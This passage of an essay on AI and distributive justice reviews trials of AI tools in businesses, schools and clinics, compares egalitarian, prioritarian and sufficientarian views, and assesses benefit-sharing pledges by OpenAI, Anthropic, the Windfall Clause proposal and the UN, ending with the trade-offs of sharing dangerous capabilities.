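Running a business is closer to that last problem, because the user has to judge which advice to follow. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly assigned 640 Kenyan small-business owners to receive either a GPT-4-based AI mentor that answered questions over WhatsApp or a standard business guide. Over five months, the mentor made no difference on average to revenue and profit. Owners who had been doing well before the trial improved by just over 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse.

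An early draft of the Kenyan paper attributed the difference to struggling owners bringing harder problems to the mentor. A later draft found that both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, and pointed instead to how owners chose among the suggestions and acted on them. Each half of the sample has only about 320 businesses, so neither effect is estimated precisely, and the loss among weaker owners needs confirmation. The difference from the customer-support study still makes sense, because a support agent can send a good suggested reply as it stands, while a shop owner who reads ten reasonable ideas must know which one fits the shop.

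School trials show that students may do better work with an AI tool but learn less. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on mathematics practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm. In Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of an after-school English programme in which teachers guided students' use of a chatbot. After six weeks, the students' English had improved by 0.23 standard deviations, a large effect for such a short course. All groups benefited, but girls and students who started with better results gained most.

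Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar drawback among adults. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the assisted group scored 50% and the others 67%. Assisted developers who asked the AI to explain things did much better than those who had it write the code. Some users therefore keep the gain only while they are using the tool.

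AI agents, which carry out whole tasks with little supervision, could change who benefits from AI, because the user's own skill might matter less if an agent does all the work. The early evidence is mixed. *AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking* (Sarkar, 2025) studied companies that use the coding tool Cursor. After an agent became Cursor's default way of writing code, companies merged 39% more changes into their software, and experienced developers accepted the agent's code more often than juniors did. The study was not a randomised trial, and accepting more code does not necessarily mean gaining more, but the results suggest that knowing what to ask for and how to check the agent's work still helps.

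Agents also make differences between models matter more. In a 2026 experiment called Project Deal, Anthropic let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for 69 employees. In runs where some people had a stronger model than others, the stronger model got better deals, and people with the weaker one did not seem to notice that they had done worse. The sample was small and the stakes were low. If the result holds for rents, wages and loans, people could lose money because of a gap in access that they cannot see, and the better agent's gains would come entirely from the other party.

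### Equal access and equal benefit

Equal access means that everyone can use the same tool on the same terms, while equal benefit means that everyone gains the same amount from it. Policymakers often aim for equal access because it is easier to measure and promise, but it is not the final goal under any of the principles.

The results of the two main experiments can be applied to the four-policy example. Suppose the government gives everyone the same assistant. If the effects follow the customer-support experiment, the worst-off group gains 34%, the middle group 14% and the best-off group nothing. If they follow the Kenyan experiment, the worst-off group loses 8%, the best-off group gains 15% and the middle group, by assumption, does not change. Applying changes in productivity or profit to welfare scores is crude, but it shows that equal access can narrow or widen the gap between the best-off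 and worst-off groups, depending on which pattern holds.

| Situation | Worst-off group | Middle group | Best-off group | Total | Distance from top to bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 20 | 50 | 80 | 150 | 60 |
| Customer-support pattern | 26.8 | 57 | 80 | 163.8 | 53.2 |
| Kenyan pattern | 18.4 | 50 | 92 | 160.4 | 73.6 |

Someone who maximises total welfare would hand out the assistant in either case. Egalitarians would welcome the customer-support pattern, which narrows the gap by almost 7 points, and object to the Kenyan one, which widens it by more than 13. Equal benefit would not satisfy them either, because raising every group by 10 points would leave the gap between top and bottom at 60.

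Prioritarians would support the assistant in the customer-support pattern whatever weight they use, since nobody loses. They would disagree about the Kenyan pattern, because the best-off group's 15% gain outweighs the worst-off group's 8% loss under log w but not under −1/w. The result reverses at an ε of about 1.35, which is close to the 1.4 that fits the English survey's weight and well above the 0.7 that fits the Dutch survey's.

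For a sufficientarian with a threshold of 25, the customer-support pattern gives everyone enough, while the Kenyan pattern leaves the worst-off group further below the threshold than before. If the threshold is 20, the Kenyan pattern is worse still, because it pushes people who had just enough below it.

In the Kenyan pattern, withholding the AI mentor would not be levelling down, because the worst-off group does better without it. A ban would still be a poor response if struggling owners could tell that the mentor was hurting them and stop using it. A ban would also deny the mentor to people who gain from it. Teaching people to use it is usually better, and there is some evidence that teaching works. In an experiment with 515 start-ups, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026, *Mapping AI into Production*) showed some of them how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Those start-ups found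 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the rest. But start-up founders are hardly the worst off, and nobody knows whether the same lessons would help a struggling shopkeeper in Nairobi.

A government can also help people who don't use AI themselves. Korom and colleagues (2025) studied an AI system from OpenAI and Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic chain, that checked clinicians' decisions during patient visits and warned them of possible mistakes. Across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, clinicians with the system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients did not report significantly better recoveries, so a health benefit remains unproven. But patients need no phone, data plan or prompting skill to benefit from a clinician's AI system, which makes this approach attractive to prioritarians and sufficientarians where most people are offline.

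Other obstacles lie outside the tool. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity, connectivity, skills, management and institutions among the reasons countries differ in what they get from AI. It recommends that developing countries adapt cheap "small AI" for specific tasks to local languages and needs, instead of building frontier models. A sufficientarian could accept this if small models brought people up to the threshold. An egalitarian might worry that it permanently leaves poorer countries with a worse tool. This worry is stronger if more of AI's uses are competitive.

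A luck egalitarian would think that an owner who left school at twelve, and so could not judge the mentor's advice, has a strong complaint even with the same access as everyone else. Experience with AI raises a similar issue. NeuronFeed's *Anthropic Economic Index shows Claude usage diversifying across lower wage tasks* reports that long-standing Claude users succeed more often than newer ones, even after controlling for task type and country. This may be because skilled people signed up first. If instead people learn by using the tool, those who got access late will be behind for a while even after everyone has it, and few of them chose to start late.

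## What AI developers and governments have promised, and what each principle would ask of them

The few companies and governments that control the strongest AI models partly determine whether people in poorer countries keep their access to AI and get help using it well. Many of them have made benefit-sharing commitments, which are public promises to share AI's gains beyond their own shareholders or citizens. Judging these commitments requires knowing what they will share, with whom, what triggers the sharing and who can enforce the promise.

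### What the developers have written

OpenAI wrote in its tax filings for 2016 and 2017, when it was purely a nonprofit, that it wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible", according to Fortune (2026). Its 2018 charter drops the egalitarian word "evenly" and has "Broadly distributed benefits" as its first heading. In the charter, OpenAI commits to using any influence it gains over the deployment of artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of all, and states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so the promise takes effect only once such systems exist and OpenAI has some influence over them. The charter doesn't specify an amount or a date, or give outsiders a way to claim a share.

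In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), listed five newer principles. The one on "universal prosperity" includes the sentence "We want a future where everyone can have an excellent life." OpenAI's own part is to give everyone easy-to-use AI with plenty of computing power. Altman leaves the sharing of income to governments, which "may need to consider new economic models". The last principle, adaptability, allows OpenAI to change its principles as long as it is open about when, how and why. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) notes that the charter had concentrated on safety and long-term risks, and suggests that the new stand against concentrated power could be a response to political pressure.

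Other developers have promised less. Google DeepMind's mission is to "ensure AI benefits everyone and helps solve the biggest ..." (quoted in Dennis, Manning et al., 2025, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' profits. Its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Dennis and colleagues note that this legal form does not require Anthropic to give away any of its profits. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how such a company balances its aims, so the general public cannot enforce the promise.

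### The OpenAI Foundation's money

OpenAI's most concrete promise concerns money. When it restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept 26% of the for-profit company, then worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience" (preparing society for the dangers AI brings). *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026) reports that the Foundation gave no time frame. In March 2026 it pledged to spend $1 billion within a year, some of which counts towards the $25 billion, according to Taylor. At that rate, spending the full $25 billion would take at least 25 years.

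The Foundation seems to be keeping the smaller pledge. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news item on its latest tax filing. OpenAI's nonprofit gave only $7.6 million in 2024 and $41 million in 2025.

The OpenAI Foundation could afford to pay out far more. The filing valued its assets at $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation, but the same rate would come to more than $8 billion a year. Almost all its wealth is in OpenAI shares, so paying out much faster would mean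 selling some. It could do that without losing control of the company, which it holds through special voting rights.

On paper, the Foundation can also enforce the mission, because it appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. But when the restructuring closed, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would largely be supervising themselves. OpenAI has said that one more director will leave the company's board and serve only on the Foundation's.

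The attorneys general of Delaware and California are more independent. The restructuring agreements require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group. That requirement does not cover prices or who gets access. Even on safety, the scholar Alnoor Ebrahim told Fortune, it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for something the mission does not mention. The same difficulty applies to distribution, because the mission specifies who should benefit but not how much each should receive.

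### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) is much more exact about amounts. It proposes that AI companies sign a binding commitment, before any of them is very rich, to donate part of any extremely large future profits. The obligation works like income tax, with bands based on the company's profit as a share of world output.

| Profit as a share of world output | Part of the profit in that band that the company donates |
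|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | None |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2,412 billion and 20% of the last $2,320 billion, which comes to about $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profit. If the company has a 1% chance of earning that much and would then owe the same sum every year, they put the cost of signing today at about $650 million, discounting future money by roughly 10% a year. At exactly 10%, the cost is nearer $1 billion. For comparison, Gilead, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave $447 million.

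Directors who agree to the clause can also cite its low expected cost as a legal defence. They have a duty to act in the company's interest, but courts judge a decision by what it was expected to be worth when it was made. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay then and were worth over $5.3 billion when he exercised them. Dennis and colleagues are less confident, because the sums due after a windfall could exceed any benefit to the company's reputation.

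The clause would apply only to very high profits. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so a company would owe nothing until its annual profit passed $120 billion, and then only one cent of each additional dollar until profit passed $1.2 trillion. A single company would have to make about $1.65 trillion in profit in a year for the clause to yield $100 billion.

O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who would receive the money. They list aims for whoever distributes it, including effectiveness, accountability and legitimacy, but say the choice of method needs further research. The clause therefore sets how much a company gives up but not how the money is shared. They also leave most of the work on enforcement to others, and admit that companies might avoid paying through accounting tricks or simply break the agreement.

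Some people would prefer to tax the profits. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this may be better overall, but say the clause needs only a few companies to agree and can send money abroad. Governments rarely send much money abroad. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023, the same number as in 2007.

Huang and Manning argue in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* that both the clause and a basic income come too late, because by the time the profits arrive, whoever controls the AI economy may be powerful enough to avoid paying. The objection is stronger against taxes, which governments have yet to pass, than against a contract signed in advance, but a company worth a large part of the world economy might ignore a contract too.

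OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, in which investors in its for-profit arm could earn only up to a high cap and the nonprofit received anything beyond it. All shareholders now own ordinary stock with no cap. To replace the cap, the OpenAI Foundation holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. From the 2025 valuation, a tenfold rise implies a company worth about $5 trillion. Like the Windfall Clause, the warrant pays out only if the company is very successful, but it gives a charity more shares without obliging the charity to spend anything.

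### Governments and the United Nations

In February 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a Global Fund on AI to build basic capacity in developing countries, including skills, data and affordable computing power. The target was $3 billion, which he said in remarks published by the UN was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue. The target amounts to less than 50 cents per person in low- and middle-income countries. In July he was still promising to present recommendations for the fund soon, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. He leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, 2026), so the fund's main sponsor may be gone before any government has to decide what to pay.

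The most systematic proposal is *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It defines benefit-sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains, and fair access to them, "under conditions of safety". Its aims are to redistribute economic gains, to transfer technology and build the capacity to use it, and to prevent the spread of dangerous capabilities. It also covers what "Global Majority" countries, roughly those of Africa, Asia and Latin America, need in place before they can benefit.

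A workshop that fed into the framework produced more specific ideas for the AI summit that India hosted in February 2026. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), they included shared public AI infrastructure modelled on India's payment system, and AI patent pools like those that widened access to medicines. The summit's declaration was supposed to commit signatories to open-weight models and culturally representative data, though such declarations are seldom binding.

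| Commitment or proposal | What it would share | With whom | Trigger | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Benefits of AGI | All of humanity | Influence over AGI | Nobody outside OpenAI |
| OpenAI's 2026 principles | Use of AI | Everyone | None | Nobody outside OpenAI |
| OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion | Grants | Health and resilience projects | None, and no date | Its own board, in practice |
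| Anthropic's purpose | Unspecified | Humanity | None | Larger shareholders |
| Google DeepMind's mission | Unspecified | Everyone | None | Nobody |
| Windfall Clause | 1% to 50% of profit above a threshold | Humanity, details open | Profit above 0.1% of world output | Left to the contract |
| UN fund | $3 billion for skills, data and computing | Developing countries | Governments paying in | Nobody |
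| Oxford framework | Money, technology and training | Global Majority countries | Governments adopting it | Nobody yet |

### Sharing as a form of rivalry

Dennis and colleagues divide governments' motives for sharing AI into economic development, self-determination for poorer countries, and the strategic interests of the countries that lead in AI. Trump administration officials, for example, have argued for spreading American AI to counter rivals' influence in emerging markets. China has its own project, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which began in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, according to Mills (2026), *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*.

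In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025), Wiaterek and Snoeij think this rivalry shapes most of what is called benefit-sharing. Poorer countries have to pick a supplier and come to depend on it. Wiaterek and Snoeij see precedents in older agreements. Countries that supplied genetic samples for research into pandemic-related products have usually failed to get the promised benefits, and space exploration, which the UN declared to be for all humankind, has mostly served the major powers. They hope that countries with bargaining power, such as India, then OpenAI's second-largest market, will demand better terms. Wiaterek and Snoeij both later helped write the Oxford framework.

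How much donors' self-interest matters depends on the principle. A vaccine works just as well if the donor wanted a UN vote in return, so a prioritarian objects only that strategic donors choose the wrong recipients. A country with a useful port may get more than a poorer one without a port. A relational egalitarian would object even if the money went to the right places, because a government that can lose its AI supply by voting the wrong way is not dealing with its supplier as an equal. However, self-interested support may last longer than charity when aid budgets fall, as they did in 2025.

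### What "benefits all of humanity" commits a company to

In the four-policy example, open sale and the universal basic version both benefit every group, so both fulfill this promise. Targeted provision gives the best-off group nothing, so on a literal reading it does not fulfill the promise, even though most prioritarians and many sufficientarians would prefer it to open sale.

An older line, from the Asilomar principles that AI researchers drew up in 2017, has the same fault. It states that AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible". If only the number of beneficiaries counts, open sale ranks level with the universal version. In *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn, 2018), John Havens of the engineering body IEEE worried that people would take the line to mean whatever each person could afford. The philosopher Patrick Lin objected that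 it assumes consequentialism, which can justify harming a few people for a larger total benefit.

Taken literally, a promise to benefit "all of humanity" addresses Lin's worry, because a technology that harms a few people does not benefit everyone. With the positional effects described earlier, open sale breaks the promise once k passes 0.06, because the worst-off group ends up worse off than before. An AI system that puts a translator out of work also breaks it, unless the translator gains more in some other way. To keep the promise, a company would have to find the people who lose and compensate them. None of the developers' texts includes a plan for doing this.

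A sufficientarian would ask for a specific minimum level of access, a date for reaching it and a rule for raising it. The closest existing example is the free version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI (2026) justifies by saying that everyone should be able to take part in the opportunities AI creates. In 2025 the company's head of policy went further and proposed a "Right to AI", including computing power, literacy and safety, in Semafor's *To get AI right, it should be a right*. But a company can make a free product worse whenever it likes. A firmer commitment might be that by 2030 anyone with an internet connection can use, for free, a model no more than two years behind the best one on sale. The minimum would then rise as models improved. This would still leave out people who are offline, so a sufficientarian who cares about outcomes would want a commitment on internet access as well.

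The floor also has to last. T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), advice to the G7 governments from a group of think tanks, warns that a few providers can restrict or withdraw access, and recommends binding access rights and clauses that guarantee continuity of access. Altman's "excellent life" is a poor substitute for a floor, because a threshold that nearly everybody falls below works much like maximising the total.

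A prioritarian would judge these promises less by their wording than by who benefits. OpenAI reports that more of its users earn under $100,000 than over it, but almost everyone in the world earns less than that, so the figure shows little about the worst off. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) reports that the 2026 round of the Foundation's People-First AI Fund gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits, all in the United States. Many of those groups help poor Americans, but few Americans are among the poorest people in the world. The Foundation's health programme is directed more closely at need, since one of its three areas is underfunded deadly diseases.

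A prioritarian would also want the Foundation to publish the weight it gives to the worse off, because its choices imply one anyway. Suppose it can pay for either a project that adds four healthy years to the lives of well-off patients or one that adds three to the lives of the worst off. If it chooses the first, it gives the worst off a weight below 1.33. The median weight was 2.6 in the Dutch survey and 7 in the English one.

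Egalitarians would want limits on the gaps. A developer might promise free users every new model within six months of paying customers, which resembles a limit on the length of a patent. But the developer could keep that promise by withholding the new model from everyone for longer. To rule out this levelling down, it would also have to commit to releasing the model.

Huang and Manning prefer to share ownership early, through public wealth funds or shares in AI companies, because people who own part of the AI economy keep some power as well as income. They note that Norway taxes oil at 78% and saves the proceeds in a fund for the whole country. The OpenAI Foundation's holdings come to about $20 for every person alive, but individuals have no share they can sell or vote with. Altman promises that democratic processes and egalitarian principles will guide key decisions about AI, which a relational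 egalitarian would want, but so far only the Foundation's directors can appoint OpenAI's directors.

### A hundred billion dollars a year

If AI companies and governments together shared $100 billion a year, four times the Foundation's whole $25 billion commitment, an equal split among 8.2 billion people would give each person about $12. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite the World Bank's estimate that one person in ten lives on the equivalent of less than $3 a day. Splitting the money among only those 820 million people would give each about $122 a year, or 33 cents a day. Taken literally, "benefits all of humanity" favours paying everyone $12. Giving poor people $122 each through a payment to everyone would cost $1 trillion a year.

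Whether $100 billion would bring everyone up to $3 a day depends on how far below that line poor people are. The World Bank measures this with the poverty gap, the average shortfall across the whole population as a share of the line, counting people above the line as having no shortfall. Dividing the poverty gap by the share of people who are poor gives the average poor person's shortfall, which has been around 30% for the Bank's earlier, lower poverty lines. If the same holds at $3, the average poor person is 90 cents a day short, and bringing all 820 million poor people exactly to the line would take about $269 billion a year.

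The line is in dollars of American purchasing power, and a dollar usually buys more in a poor country. If it buys twice as much, the $100 billion is worth $200 billion there and covers about three-quarters of the shortfall. It would cover all of the shortfall only if a dollar bought about 2.7 times as much and officials knew exactly how much each person lacked and could deliver the money at no cost. Inflation since 2021, the year whose prices the line uses, raises the amount needed further, and this calculation leaves it out.

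A sufficientarian therefore has to choose whom to help. If the 820 million people fall into three equal groups, living on $2.70, $2.10 and $1.50 a day, their average shortfall is 90 cents. The table shows where each group ends up if the $100 billion buys $200 billion worth of goods.

| Rule | Group at $2.70 | Group at $2.10 | Group at $1.50 | People at or above $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same payment to each | $3.37 | $2.77 | $2.17 | 273 million |
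| Most people over the line | $3.00 | $3.00 | $2.30 | 547 million |
| Poorest first | $2.77 | $2.77 | $2.77 | None |

A sufficientarian who wants as few people as possible below the line would help those nearest it first. That gets two-thirds of the people below the line over it and leaves the poorest at $2.30. One who adds up shortfalls would reject equal payments, because they waste money on lifting the people nearest the line past it. But this sufficientarian could not choose between helping the nearest first and helping the poorest first, because both leave the same total shortfall. One who gives extra weight to larger shortfalls would help the poorest first, and then nobody reaches $3. As with other thresholds, helping the poorest first is easier to defend if $3 is just a convenient number than if it marks the difference between eating and not eating. On these assumptions, about $35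 billion more a year would remove the need to choose, which is a good reason to set the floor before the budget.

The choice is easier for prioritarians because the sum is fixed. If welfare rises with income in the same way for everyone, they would all help the poorest first, whatever ε they prefer. Their disagreements about weights matter when the alternative is something other than cash, such as research that might help more people by a smaller amount. For a global egalitarian, none of the three rules achieves much, because raising a person's income from $2.10 to $2.77 a day closes only about 0.5% of the gap with someone on $50,000 a year, or about $137 a day.

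### Cash or access

As Dennis and colleagues argue, people may value cash more than a gift of AI worth the same amount, because they can spend it on AI or on anything else. In 2025 a standard ChatGPT subscription cost $240 a year worldwide, at least 20% of the average annual income in low-income countries. OpenAI introduced a cheaper plan in India later that year. Someone who lives on $2.10 a day would almost certainly rather have $122 than half a subscription.

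But access often costs the giver much less than its price. A company that lets a million more people use an existing model pays for the extra computing but not for the research, whereas a cash gift costs it the full amount. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh add that foreign aid often arrives with conditions and distortions, and that mobile phones have helped people in poor countries earn a living, learn and deal with emergencies without most of these problems. Their argument works best for a tool that people can use without much else, but an AI assistant needs a phone, electricity and a data plan. As the Kenyan trial showed, it may also need a user who can tell good advice from bad.

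Each form of sharing also has its own problems. If a developer charges less in poor countries, users in rich ones can get the lower price by using a virtual private network, software that hides their location. Cash sent through a government may go to its supporters, while cash sent straight to individuals lets outsiders decide how resources are shared within another country.

The right choice depends partly on how one defines enough. If the floor is an income, cash provides it directly. If it is a capability, such as being able to get sound medical advice, a company might do better to pay for AI systems in clinics, like the one in Kenya. Prioritarians would pick whichever does more for the worst off. Egalitarians have a reason to want access as well as cash, because some of the most valuable systems are not for sale.

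### Capabilities too dangerous to share

Some of those systems are not for sale because people could use them to cause harm. A model that helps a laboratory design a vaccine may also help someone design a virus. Dennis and colleagues therefore see a tension between sharing capable models and keeping them from people who would misuse them. The Oxford framework has its third aim for the same reason.

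The tension is sharpest for open-weight models, because once the weights are released, developers cannot take access away from anyone, including people who misuse the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) credits open release with letting communities in developing regions study and adapt frontier AI, but says developers should weigh this benefit at each stage against the additional risk of releasing a particular model.

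A developer can share the use of a model without releasing it openly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a joint AI project led by the United States, describes two ways to do this. Users in participating countries could send requests to a central model, or the project could transfer the model to a licensed organisation in each country, which would serve users there. The second option gives a country more independence but creates more places where the model could be stolen. The proposal also includes an argument for sharing with countries outside the project, since careless or malicious use of AI anywhere could threaten rich countries too. Poorer countries might accept safety rules in return for access, much as they share genetic resources in return for benefits under the Convention on Biological Diversity. Wiaterek and Snoeij's account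 of how that bargain turned out suggests that poorer countries should ask for the access to come first.

A sufficientarian can accept restrictions more easily than an egalitarian can. Few people need help with virology to live decently, so a developer could withhold that help from the public and still provide the floor. But a hospital in Malawi that cannot get the tools to find security flaws in its computer systems may fall below the floor when attackers get the same tools. A prioritarian would add that the poorest people are often the least protected when something goes wrong, as they were when COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, so restricting a dangerous model may help them more than sharing it.

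Restricting a dangerous capability is difficult for an egalitarian because somebody always keeps it. If two governments and a few companies keep it, the restriction protects everyone but widens the gap in power. Withholding it from everybody would avoid this, and would not be levelling down because potential victims would gain. But it would also give up whatever good the capability could do. The alternative is to let other countries help decide who may use it and for what.
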